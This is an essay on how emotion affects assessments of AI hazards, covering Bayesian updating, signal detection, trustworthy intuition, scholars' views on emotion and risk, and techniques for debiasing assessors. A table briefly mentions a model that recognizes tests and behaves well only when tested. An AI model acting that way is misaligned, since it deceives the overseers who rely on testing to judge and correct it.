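Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, had 589 Americans judge selections from a list of 100 uses of AI. Five fairly independent qualities accounted for 91.4% of the differences in acceptability between uses: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. These qualities explain why people accept some uses more than others, so they are compatible with the single factor, which explains why some people object more than others across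 all uses. One person may object more than another to every use of AI, while both think that an AI judge is worse than an AI illustrator.

In the last of the four studies, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited earlier participants back after 75 or 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. The long delay makes it unlikely that the task produced the attitude. But it doesn't show whether people refused on principle or because they doubted the AI would grade accurately, since they could have held either view for that long.

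### Objections of principle and estimates of risk

An objection of principle is a moral position, not a faulty estimate of risk, though its consequence insensitivity may look like a failure to respond to evidence. Someone can think that a defendant is owed a hearing by another human being without believing that an AI judge would make more mistakes. Proof that it makes fewer would not answer her objection, and she would be right to say so in a survey.

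*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measures principled opposition with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The measure leaves out objections that depend on expected results, such as civilian deaths or the risk of escalation, because measuring those requires questions that vary the results. A person can agree with all three statements and still think that autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

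In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello accepts part of the reply by granting that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable. But she questions whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. One of her co-authors has argued that moral objections should respond to evidence, because a principle held regardless of consequences can go badly wrong. His example was the condemnation of homosexuality by majorities in many populations.

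*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* supports the authors' suspicion. It argues that people, including specialists in AI ethics, tend to treat situations that merely stir their feelings as moral problems, and find their reasons afterwards. It suggests that people err towards suspicion because overlooking a cheat used to do them more harm than suspecting an honest partner. If this is right, some objections of principle began as discomfort. But feelings also lie behind principles that hardly anyone would give up, such as the ban on torture, so an objection's origin in discomfort is a reason to ask for an argument, not to reject the objection.

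The reply is right that the survey measured objections to AI rather than estimates of its danger. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked opponents whether they would still object if AI proved beneficial. The answers don't show that these people's estimates of danger would also stay fixed. An assessor should therefore ask two separate questions: "Would you still object if this system never harmed anyone?" and "How likely is it to delete current records this year?" A person who answers yes to the first may still answer the second carefully.

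A principled objection becomes a problem for risk assessment if a person thinks harm is likely because she thinks the system is wrong. The two-by-two experiment can test for this. If stronger evidence raises principled opponents' danger ratings by 40 points, as it does everyone else's, they are responding to the evidence, even if they would still ban the agent. If it raises them by only 5, the ratings probably express the objection rather than an estimate of danger, unless they were already close to 100 and had no room to rise. Likewise, if an enthusiast thinks building more capable AI is right whatever the consequences, and his danger ratings stay near zero after 30 wrong deletions, they probably express that belief rather than an estimate.

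## How much evidence a feeling carries

An experiment can show that discomfort raised someone's estimate of danger, but the higher estimate may be more accurate. An engineer who feels uneasy about an AI agent may have noticed a flaw that she can't yet describe. To find out how strong a sign of danger her unease is, she can compare how often she feels it when there is danger with how often she feels it when there is none.

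### Updating an estimate

Bayes' rule is the formula for changing a probability in response to an observation. It is simplest when written with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

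Suppose the engineer checks agents for companies that want to install them, and 10% of the agents she sees are dangerous, meaning they would destroy important data within a year. Before she examines an agent, the odds that it is dangerous are 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. She feels afraid of 80% of the dangerous agents and 60% of the safe ones, so her fear has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33. When she feels afraid of an agent, the odds rise to 0.148, a probability of about 13%.

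If she were afraid of only 10% of the safe agents, the likelihood ratio would be 8. The odds would rise to 0.889 and the probability to about 47%. She would fear the same share of dangerous agents as before, and the fear might feel just as strong. It would be better evidence only because she felt it less often about safe agents. An engineer who remembers the times when her fear proved right, but forgets the times when she was afraid and nothing happened, can't calculate its likelihood ratio.

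Feeling calm can also be evidence. If she usually fears 80% of dangerous agents and 60% of safe ones, and feels no fear of this one, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.4, and the probability of danger falls from 10% to about 5%. If she usually fears only 10% of safe agents, it falls to about 2%. An enthusiast who is never afraid learns nothing from feeling calm, because he would feel calm whether or not the agent was dangerous.

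### When capability causes both the feeling and the hazard

Identity threat can be evidence of a hazard, because the abilities that make people feel less special can also make a system more dangerous. An AI result in mathematics, for example, can affect both mathematicians' standing and computer security. Someone who doesn't know how capable a system is may therefore learn something about the hazard from feeling threatened.

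Suppose that half of all AI systems are highly capable. Of these, 20% are hazardous and 70% make people feel that their identity is under threat. Among the less capable systems, 2% are hazardous and 10% feel threatening. Out of 1,000 systems, the numbers would be:

| | High capability | Low capability | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Systems** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| **Hazardous** | 100 | 10 | 110 |
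| **Threatening to identity** | 350 | 50 | 400 |
| **Both hazardous and threatening** | 70 | 1 | 71 |

A person who knows nothing about a system's capability should start with an 11% probability that it is hazardous. If she feels threatened, the system is one of the 400 in the third row, of which 71 are hazardous, so the probability rises to about 18%. If she doesn't feel threatened, the probability falls to 6.5%, because 39 of the other 600 are hazardous.

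Her feeling is evidence of hazard only because it is evidence of capability. It raises the probability that the system is highly capable from 50% to 87.5% (350 / 400), and the probability of hazard follows from that:

0.875 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.1775

Someone who already knows that a system is highly capable learns nothing more about whether it is hazardous from feeling threatened by it. The probability of hazard is 20% among all highly capable systems (100 / 500) and also 20% among those that feel threatening (70 / 350). If she knows the system is less capable, the probability is 2% whether or not she feels threatened.

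This result assumes that, among equally capable systems, hazardous ones are no more likely than safe ones to make people feel threatened, which statisticians call conditional independence. The assumption can fail. For example, a voice that sounds exactly like a person's may disturb listeners and also help a fraudster, even if the model behind it is no more capable than others. Suppose people felt threatened by 80 of the 100 hazardous systems in the first column and 270 of the 400 safe ones. The total would still be 350, but the probability of hazard would be 80 / 350, or about 23%. The feeling would then add a little evidence of hazard beyond what she knew about capability, but she would learn more by checking what the voice could do.

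An assessor who overlooks the common cause may count capability twice. For someone who doesn't know how capable the model is, feeling threatened has a likelihood ratio of about 1.75. If an assessor has already read the test results and starts from 20%, multiplying her odds by that ratio would raise her estimate to 30%. A colleague who works with the model every day and no longer finds it threatening might make the opposite mistake, treating his lack of feeling as a sign of safety. If he used the likelihood ratio for an uninformed person who feels no threat, about 0.56, he would lower his estimate from 20% to 12% without any new evidence.

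### Telling danger from safety

An assessor who is often alarmed may be good at noticing danger or may need little evidence before raising the alarm. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that it applies wherever people have to tell two kinds of stimuli apart. Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of a radiologist who examines a scan for a tumour. Her report depends on how much information she can get from the scan and on her criterion, the amount of evidence she needs before she reports a tumour.

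Assessors of AI can make the same two kinds of error as the radiologist. The hit rate is the share of dangerous systems for which an assessor raises the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe systems for which he or she does so. The ability to tell danger from safety is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formula assumes that an assessor's sense of alarm follows one bell curve across safe systems and another of equal width across dangerous systems. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, which is zero for an assessor who guesses.

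Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, review the same agents, of which 10% are dangerous.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit rate** | 80% | 93% |
| **False-alarm rate** | 30% | 54% |
| **Criterion, in standard deviations from the average safe agent** | 0.52 above | 0.10 below |
| **Probability of danger after an alarm** | 23% | 16% |
| **Probability of danger after no alarm** | 3% | 2% |

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling dangerous agents from safe ones, because d′ is about 1.37 for both (0.842 + 0.524 for Ana and 1.476 − 0.100 for Ben). Ben misses fewer dangerous agents only because he raises the alarm more readily. For the same reason, an alarm from Ben is weaker evidence of danger than one from Ana, while his silence is slightly stronger evidence of safety.

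Feeling alone could produce the difference between Ana's rates and Ben's. If a bad night's sleep raised Ana's sense of alarm by 0.62 standard deviations for every agent, her rates would match Ben's. Enthusiasm could lower her rates to about 60% and 13%, again with almost no change in d′. A feeling improves her ability to tell the two kinds of agent apart only if it raises her sense of alarm more for dangerous agents than for safe ones.

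### When a low threshold is right

Out of 1,000 agents, 100 of them dangerous, Ben would catch 13 more dangerous ones than Ana and raise 216 more false alarms. His criterion is therefore better than hers if a miss does more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm (216 / 13). If a miss destroys $200,000 worth of records and a false alarm wastes $500 of an engineer's time, a miss does 400 times as much harm, and the company should prefer Ben's criterion. But if each false alarm kept a useful diagnostic system out of a hospital for a year, the ratio could easily be below 17.

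A low threshold is harder to justify when the danger is rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 agents were dangerous, Ben would catch 1.3 more of them on average but raise about 238 more false alarms. A miss would have to be roughly 183 times as bad as a false alarm to justify the lower threshold. Some of the harms people fear from AI would be far worse than that, so it can be reasonable to investigate them even when they are improbable.

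A good reason to raise the alarm doesn't make the danger more likely. When Ben raises the alarm, there is only a 16% chance that the agent is dangerous. He is right to ask for a check, but he would be wrong to tell the company that the agent will probably destroy its records. If he often overstates the danger this way, his colleagues may stop listening, and his false alarms will then cost more than $500 each.

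To measure d′ and the criterion, a company needs cases with known outcomes. It could give Ana descriptions of 20 agents that failed a deletion test and 20 that passed, withhold the results, and ask which agents she would stop. Even then, if she stopped 16 of the 20 that failed, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Many feared harms have no known outcomes, so an assessor has to judge a feeling by whether the person could have learned it from experience.

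### Conditions for trustworthy intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to mostly agree about intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions served them well. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind, often without the person knowing what the cue was.

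Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" describes nurses who could tell that newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

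Such intuition can develop only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a similar consensus among researchers that expertise emerges only under particular conditions. The regularity may be probabilistic. For example, a poker player can learn which bets are good even though good bets sometimes lose.

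Long-term political forecasting fails the test, according to Kahneman and Klein. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex. Poor forecasts by one group of experts don't prove that the task is impossible, but they are good evidence against trusting an expert's hunch about such events.

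People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and confirmed his predictions. Someone who assesses AI agents and blocks every one she fears faces a milder version of this problem, because she never finds out which were safe.

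The same conditions can be applied to AI hazards, with very different results.

| Hazard | Feedback | How far to trust an experienced person's intuition |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in code written by an AI agent** | Often within minutes, when the code fails a test | Quite far, for familiar kinds of code |
| **A chatbot complying with a forbidden request** | Within seconds | Quite far for one model, less for its successor |
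| **Fraud using AI voices** | Days or weeks, but victims may never notice the best fakes | Somewhat, for the kinds of fraud that people report |
| **Misbehaviour by a model that recognizes tests** | Misleading, because it may behave well only when tested | Very little |
| **Widespread job losses** | Years, with many other possible causes | Very little |
| **Human extinction** | None from which anyone could learn | Not at all as a trained intuition |

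An assessor can distrust an intuition of danger without rejecting the danger itself. If fear of extinction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, she should leave her estimate where the other evidence puts it, which may be high. One engineer's confidence that extinction won't happen deserves no more weight than another's dread.

People who are good at one task can be poor at a closely related one, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a researcher who can predict which training methods will work may have no special insight into how a government would respond to mass unemployment.

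How sure someone feels is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each of them and could predict how they would perform in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his conviction did not fade. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well pieces of information fit together rather than on how good they are. Ten news stories about the same AI accident may therefore make a reader surer without giving her ten pieces of evidence.

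### The dispute over emotion and risk

Scholars of risk disagree about whether a feeling should serve only as evidence of the probability of harm.

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that intense emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of it should be worth about 10 cents. For a $20 fine, which arouses less feeling, the median answers were $1 and $18 for the same chances.

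Sunstein's own experiment is less convincing. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description of the cancer, the average rose from $71 for a risk of one in a million to $194 for one in 100,000, an increase of 173%. With a gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, an increase of 81%. The difference between the percentages was not statistically significant, and in dollars the two increases were nearly the same ($123 and $108). Even the students who read the plain description would pay less than three times as much to remove ten times the risk, so strong emotion can't be the only reason people neglect probability.

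People who neglect probability can underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. Sunstein mentions a study in which people learned that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Across 40,000 trips, the chance is about 1%. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) warn that fear leads people to exaggerate the benefits of precautions. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein recommends vivid reminders of past disasters to make people take neglected risks seriously.

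Paul Slovic thinks feeling and analysis complement each other, because analysis can correct a feeling and a feeling can show an analyst what people value. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a slow, deliberate system that uses rules such as probability calculus from a fast, intuitive one that helped humans survive for most of their history. Slovic also found that members of the public estimated annual deaths about as experts did, but rated the risks differently. He inferred that their idea of risk also included factors such as whether people had chosen the risk and whether it was fairly shared.

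The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012) that emotions can be a form of moral insight. She says sympathy and indignation help people notice unfairness or a loss of autonomy that a cost-benefit calculation leaves out. She cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who lost the ability to feel emotions after brain damage. They still did well on intelligence tests and knew in the abstract that lying and stealing were wrong, but they treated others badly and took gambles that most people would refuse. This is evidence that people need emotion to make good practical decisions, but it doesn't show that any particular emotion is correct.

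Roeser accepts that emotions can be wrong about facts, and she is most cautious about fear and disgust. Disgust at cyborgs or human–animal hybrids may reflect only prejudice, she writes, but it may also alert people to unclear responsibilities towards such beings or the chance that they will develop in unforeseen ways. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser (2007) says that intuitions are a bad guide to the size of a risk but may be a legitimate guide to whether it is morally acceptable. Roeser (2019) adds in a presentation that science and statistics should inform moral emotions to prevent probability neglect, while moral emotions should inform decisions to prevent "complexity neglect".

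In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), another legal scholar, Dan Kahan, argues that people use emotion to judge which attitude to a risk fits their values. Egalitarians, for example, tend to worry about industrial technologies because condemning them is a way to condemn the inequality that commerce creates, whereas individualists tend to dismiss the same dangers because they value free markets. If people are judging what a policy would express, they have little reason to change their minds when the probability of harm changes. Kahan cites a survey in which 87% of opponents of stricter gun control said that banning law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection would be wrong even if gun control greatly reduced crime. These respondents resemble the consequence-insensitive opponents of AI in Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' surveys.

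Kahan and his colleagues, including Slovic, tested this account with nanotechnology, about which some 80% of participants had heard little or nothing. If emotion is a shortcut for people who lack information, it should matter less to those who know more. Instead, feelings about nanotechnology had more influence, relative to factors such as gender and ideology, among people who already knew something about it. They also explained more of the variation in opinion among people who received information before giving their views.

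Kahan says the result is not conclusive, and there is a simple alternative explanation. Reading that nanoparticles might damage the lungs may lead a person both to raise her estimate of the risk and to dislike the technology more. Feelings and risk ratings would then match more closely among informed people even if neither caused the other. Kahan rejects the idea that emotion is a by-product of risk judgments, partly because of the experiments by Finucane and colleagues, but those experiments did not measure feeling directly.

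A hospital's choice of an AI system can show where the four scholars disagree. Suppose the system would decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. Tests suggest that its mistakes would cause four deaths a year, compared with six now. But three of the four would be patients who speak little English, compared with one of the six now, and a patients' group is indignant.

All four could accept these figures. Roeser would say the indignation reveals an unfairness that the total does not show. Kahan would ask what approving the system would express about equality, and would expect people with different values to react differently. Slovic would want the hospital to consider both the figures and the feeling. Sunstein would worry that the group had overlooked the two lives saved, but he also thinks governments should be especially concerned about risks concentrated among disadvantaged people.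 They disagree mostly about what matters and how much say the public should have in deciding it.

Sunstein, Slovic and Kahan disagree about why the public and experts rate risks differently. Sunstein attributes much of the gap to the public's ignorance of facts and neglect of probability. Slovic attributes more of it to the public's broader idea of risk. Kahan thinks that values shape what people believe about the facts. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, a reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic (2006) argue that a democracy cannot simply dismiss such beliefs as failures of reasoning, and that cultural values influence experts too. But a belief about how many people will die can be wrong even if values shaped it. Roeser and Sunstein differ least about likelihood, since both want evidence to correct feelings about it.

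The hospital can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking the patients' group two questions. The first is whether they would still object if the four deaths were spread evenly among all patients. If they would, fairness is not their only concern. The second is how many deaths they expect. If they expect ten instead of four, they are disputing the test results, and the hospital should ask what they know that the testers don't.

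## Reducing the influence of feeling on assessors

Some feelings, such as irritation after a bad night's sleep, give an assessor no information about an AI system. Psychologists have tested several ways to keep such feelings from affecting judgments, and others to make people less defensive when something threatens their identity. Researchers have tried only a few of these methods on judgments of AI, mostly to see whether people would accept AI rather than whether they judged its dangers correctly.

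### Naming the source of a mood

Before estimating a risk, the assessor writes down her mood and anything unrelated to the system that might have caused it. This should help because, according to *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003), people often judge a thing by how they feel while thinking about it, and assume by default that the feeling is relevant. Once they see that something else caused the feeling, they stop using it as information. A vague mood is easier to attribute to the wrong cause than anger, because people usually know what they are angry about.

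Schwarz and Clore first tested the idea in two experiments published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event in their lives. The researchers had told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed, and others that it tended to make people elated. Recalling a sad event lowered students' satisfaction with their lives less if they could blame the room for their mood. In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer had first drawn their attention to the weather. In both experiments, pointing out a possible source of people's mood affected their answers only if they were in a bad mood.

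The weather result has not held up. Data Colada, a blog about the reliability of behavioural research, concludes that the data now available overwhelmingly contradict the idea that the day's weather affects reported life satisfaction. If rain doesn't make people less satisfied, a question about rain can't have cancelled its effect. The theory could still be right, as Data Colada points out, but that leaves the first experiment to support it, which had only about ten students in each of its six conditions.

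Gasper and Clore tested the technique on judgments of risk in *The persistent use of negative affect by anxious individuals to estimate risk* (1998). People who were seldom anxious gave lower risk estimates after attributing their current anxiety to an irrelevant source, but habitually anxious people did not. In a later experiment, the technique worked for both groups when they assumed that the judgment should be based on facts, not feelings. An assessor who names her mood should therefore also remind herself to estimate from the facts, though none of these experiments concerned AI.

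### Understanding what caused an emotion

In *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*, Yip and Côté (2013) report two experiments on people's ability to work out which event caused an emotion. Anxiety about something unrelated to the decision made people less willing to take a risk, and the effect was stronger among those who were worse at identifying the cause of an emotion. In the second experiment, telling participants where their anxiety came from removed this difference.

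The result supports naming the source of a feeling, at least for people who would not identify it themselves. It doesn't show that a course in understanding emotions would help, because Yip and Côté measured people's ability to understand emotions but didn't teach it. They also measured willingness to take risks, which can change even if a person's estimate of how likely the harm is stays the same.

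Côté told the Rotman School of Management that anxiety caused by the decision itself is useful information and may be a sign to be cautious. If a manager became anxious when she read the list of files that her company's AI agent can delete, she should find out which files worried her and whether they are backed up, rather than try to talk herself out of the anxiety.

### Self-affirmation

An assessor who feels outdone by a machine can spend a few minutes writing about a value or skill that the machine doesn't threaten. According to self-affirmation theory, this reminds her that her worth doesn't depend on the threatened skill, so she has less need to defend herself against unwelcome evidence. EBSCO's *Self-affirmation Theory* warns that the exercise can backfire if it reinforces a bias or concerns the same area of life as the threat.

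Research on political beliefs gives mixed support for self-affirmation. *New research on political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2011) describes three experiments in which self-affirmation substantially reduced false beliefs among the people most likely to hold them. However, it rarely made people more willing to accept new information that contradicted their views. Several research teams later tested different versions of self-affirmation on political attitudes, factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and opinions of news sources, and consistently found little effect.

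The most relevant test on AI involved experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Moone (2026), in *Study*, describes two experiments in which auditors wrote about either their strongest or their weakest professional skill, then worked through a case that included good advice based partly on an AI system. Those who wrote about their weakest skill discounted the advice more. The second experiment added a group who wrote about their commute, so the researchers could check whether writing about a strength reduced the discounting or writing about a weakness increased it. They suggest that many auditors already feel inadequate about AI without prompting.

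Isaac Yamoah, one of the researchers, cites a survey in which 88% of auditors said that AI tools could undermine professional judgment. Yamoah (2026) thinks a threat to professional identity explains auditors' aversion better than a rational reaction to immature tools does. The experiments give him some support, since writing about a skill does not make a tool more mature. But the surveyed auditors could still be right that the tools could undermine judgment, whatever their reasons for saying so.

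In *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, Nunes (2026) randomly assigned 200 people with work experience to a self-affirmation exercise or a control task, then described a company introducing an AI system. The exercise improved people's mood but did not change their trust in AI, their acceptance of it or their sense of job insecurity. These results differ from the auditors', perhaps because the auditors did a task from their own profession, while Nunes's participants read about an imaginary workplace.

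### Remedies for users of voice assistants

In 2022, marketing researchers reported two studies of people who owned voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. In the first, 238 owners in the United Kingdom completed two surveys six months apart. Those who thought their assistant was more humanlike tended to feel a greater threat to human identity, and people who felt that threat tended to worry more about privacy (indirect coefficient .097). Seeing the assistant as more humanlike also went with greater trust and, through trust, greater satisfaction (.045). The link between humanlikeness and identity threat was strongest among long-time owners who felt close to their assistant.

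The researchers did not vary how humanlike the assistant was, so the survey can't show that identity threat caused the worry about privacy. Someone who believes her kitchen device has its own intentions has a reason to worry about what it does with her recordings.

The second study tested three remedies on Alexa users in a field experiment. Of the 720 people invited, 601 completed two surveys a week apart. A control group only answered the surveys. Across the whole sample, people who felt more identity threat felt less able to manage the assistant and their data, especially if they had owned it for a long time. The researchers tested whether each remedy weakened this link among long-term owners. In the table, a larger number means the remedy weakened the link more.

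| Remedy | What users received | Weakening of the link |
|---|---|---|
| **Awareness** | An account of how Amazon stores voice recordings and uses them to improve Alexa | .118 (*p* < .05) |
| **Instructions** | The same account, with steps for changing the settings | .104 (*p* < .10) |
| **Action** | The account, the steps and a request to change the settings for a week | .176 (*p* < .01) |

The request to act had the clearest effect. Of the people who received it, 55% changed how long Amazon kept their recordings, compared with 25% of those who received only the instructions. The effect of the instructions alone was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

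A person who deletes her recordings has less to lose in a leak, so she is right to feel more in control. The third remedy therefore reduced the hazard and also helped people cope with a feeling. The experiment didn't test whether people's beliefs about privacy became more accurate, and it followed them for only a week.

The results may not carry over to current AI systems. People mostly gave the voice assistants of the time short spoken commands, whereas they hold long conversations with today's chatbots and let agents change files. These newer systems may seem more humanlike, and they can do harm that a privacy setting won't prevent. Everyone in the two studies had chosen to use an assistant, so the results provide little evidence about people who refuse to have one. For a current system, the remedy most worth trying is to give people control over a particular danger. For the manager, that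 would mean being able to revoke the agent's permission to delete files.

### Considering the opposite and explaining one's reasons

An assessor can consider the opposite by writing down why their expectation of harm, or of no harm, might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argue that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. In one of their experiments, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Some were told only to be fair, and their views still moved further apart. Others were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study's methods the same way if its results had favoured the other side, and their views did not move apart.

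A British survey experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees later tested a brief version of the technique against anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. The technique reduced the bias, though how much seemed to depend on the setting. This is encouraging for a panel that has just heard an alarming or reassuring figure, but neither experiment was about AI or measured the effect of dread.

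Listing two or three opposing reasons is probably better than listing ten. Schwarz and Clore describe research showing that people also draw conclusions from how hard it is to think of examples. An assessor who struggles to find a tenth reason why an agent might be safe could take the difficulty as a sign that the agent is dangerous.

Accountability means that the assessor knows in advance that she will have to explain her judgment. This should make her look for reasons that another person would accept, and her own fear is seldom enough. In 1998, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock showed people a film clip that made them angry, then asked them to judge unrelated cases of negligence. Participants who expected to explain their judgments were just as angry as the others, but their anger had less influence on how severely they wanted to punish the defendants.

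In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people learn of it before they form an opinion, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect to be asked how they reached their judgment rather than whether it turned out well. If the manager knows that her director loves the new agent, she may give the low estimate he wants. If she has already announced her estimate, she may put her effort into defending it.

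The test closest to the AI case concerned trust in automation. In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students do a simulated flying task with a computerized aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to make errors by following the aid. So accountability may help reduce complacency as well as excessive alarm.

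### Changing how the case is presented

A colleague can hide from the assessor whether a person or an AI took an action. He gives her a report that says "the operator deleted 400 current records", and she estimates how likely this is to happen again. He then tells her whether the operator was a person or an AI, and she may change her estimate if she writes down why. This should work because a label she hasn't seen can't influence her first estimate.

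Experiments have repeatedly shown that people judge the same material differently when it is labelled as coming from an AI or a computer. In Nikolova and colleagues' study, people rated the same slogans lower if they thought an AI had written them. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes a growing body of research in which people discount identical advice more heavily when it comes from a computer. These studies concern quality and advice, but their method would also suit judgments of danger.

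As in the substitution test, some differences between a person and an AI affect the hazard, so the report should state them directly, for example "the operator does 2,000 jobs a year". Some reports can't hide that the operator is an AI, since assessors won't believe, for example, that a human clerk edited 50,000 files overnight.

Rating several hazards side by side also helps assessors judge how large a risk is. An assessor who looks at one hazard alone can easily tell how it makes her feel, but may not know whether a 0.1% chance of losing a year's orders is large. She will find that easier to judge if she can compare it with the chances of a disk failure, a ransomware attack and an employee's mistake.

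The psychologist Christopher Hsee demonstrated the principle in 1996 with two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24 against $20), but those who saw both offered more for the larger one ($27 against $19). In 2018, a large international project replicated a related experiment of Hsee's, though it tested only how people judge an item seen alone.

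Researchers have not properly tested whether comparing hazards side by side improves judgments of AI hazards. Brauner and colleagues asked each person about 15 possible developments in AI, but had no group that rated only one. The choice of comparisons can also distort a rating, because almost any hazard looks milder beside nuclear war than beside a minor injury. The list should include hazards clearly larger and clearly smaller than the one being assessed, and every assessor should get the same list.

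### Checking that judgments become more accurate

The main danger with all these techniques is that they may lower fear without making judgments more accurate. In a pilot study, *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (2023), 20 students scored lower on scales of realistic threat and identity threat after a lesson with ChatGPT, although their belief about whether AI would replace workers did not change. They may have learned something true about its limits, or just got used to it. Similarly, the AI-supported advice in the auditor experiments was good, so auditors who relied on it more did better. An exercise that made them trust bad advice too would have looked just as successful.

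Researchers can test a technique by counting an assessor's hits and false alarms, before and after she uses it, on cases already known to be dangerous or safe. For example, an assessor might review 50 agents that failed a deletion test and 50 that passed, without knowing which are which. She then uses one of two techniques and reviews 100 new agents of similar difficulty.

| | Before | After technique A | After technique B |
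|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarms about the 50 dangerous agents** | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| **Alarms about the 50 safe agents** | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| **Correct judgments out of 100** | 70 | 70 | 80 |

Both techniques halve her false alarms, but technique A also makes her miss ten more dangerous agents. Technique A has only made her less ready to raise the alarm, while technique B has improved her d′, the measure of how well she tells dangerous agents from safe ones. A company that counted only false alarms, or asked her how calm she felt, could not tell which technique had improved her judgment.

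One assessor's results are not enough to choose a technique. With 100 cases each time, the margin of error on the change in correct judgments is about 12, so the gain of ten from technique B could be luck. The company should combine results from several assessors. It should also include a control group who do something neutral, such as writing about their commute, because people may improve with practice alone. Even a clear gain on deleted records may not carry over to judgments of dangers such as human extinction, where the correct answer is unknown.

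### Treating worried and unworried assessors alike

Using these techniques only on people who seem too frightened, or only on those who seem complacent, shifts a panel's average in a direction the organizer could have predicted before anyone looked at the evidence.

Suppose that a panel has eight members, and that the evidence alone would lead each of them to put the chance of some harm at 20%. Dread adds ten percentage points to the estimates of four members, and enthusiasm takes ten from the estimates of the other four. A technique that works perfectly would have these effects:

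| Who uses the technique | Worried members | Unworried members | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| **Worried members only** | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| **Unworried members only** | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| **Everyone** | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each one-sided correction makes four people more accurate but makes the panel's average less accurate. If most of the panel had been worried, correcting only the worried members might have brought the average closer to 20%, but the organizer couldn't have been sure of that without knowing the right answer.

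Even a useless technique can seem to work if only one side uses it. People's estimates vary somewhat from day to day, so those who gave the highest figures will tend to give lower ones when asked again. If 70% of the variation between members is stable and the rest is chance, then without any technique the worried group's average would fall from 30% to about 27%, and the unworried group's would rise from 10% to about 13%. An organizer who asked only the worried members again would lower the panel's average from 20% to 18.5% and might credit the technique.

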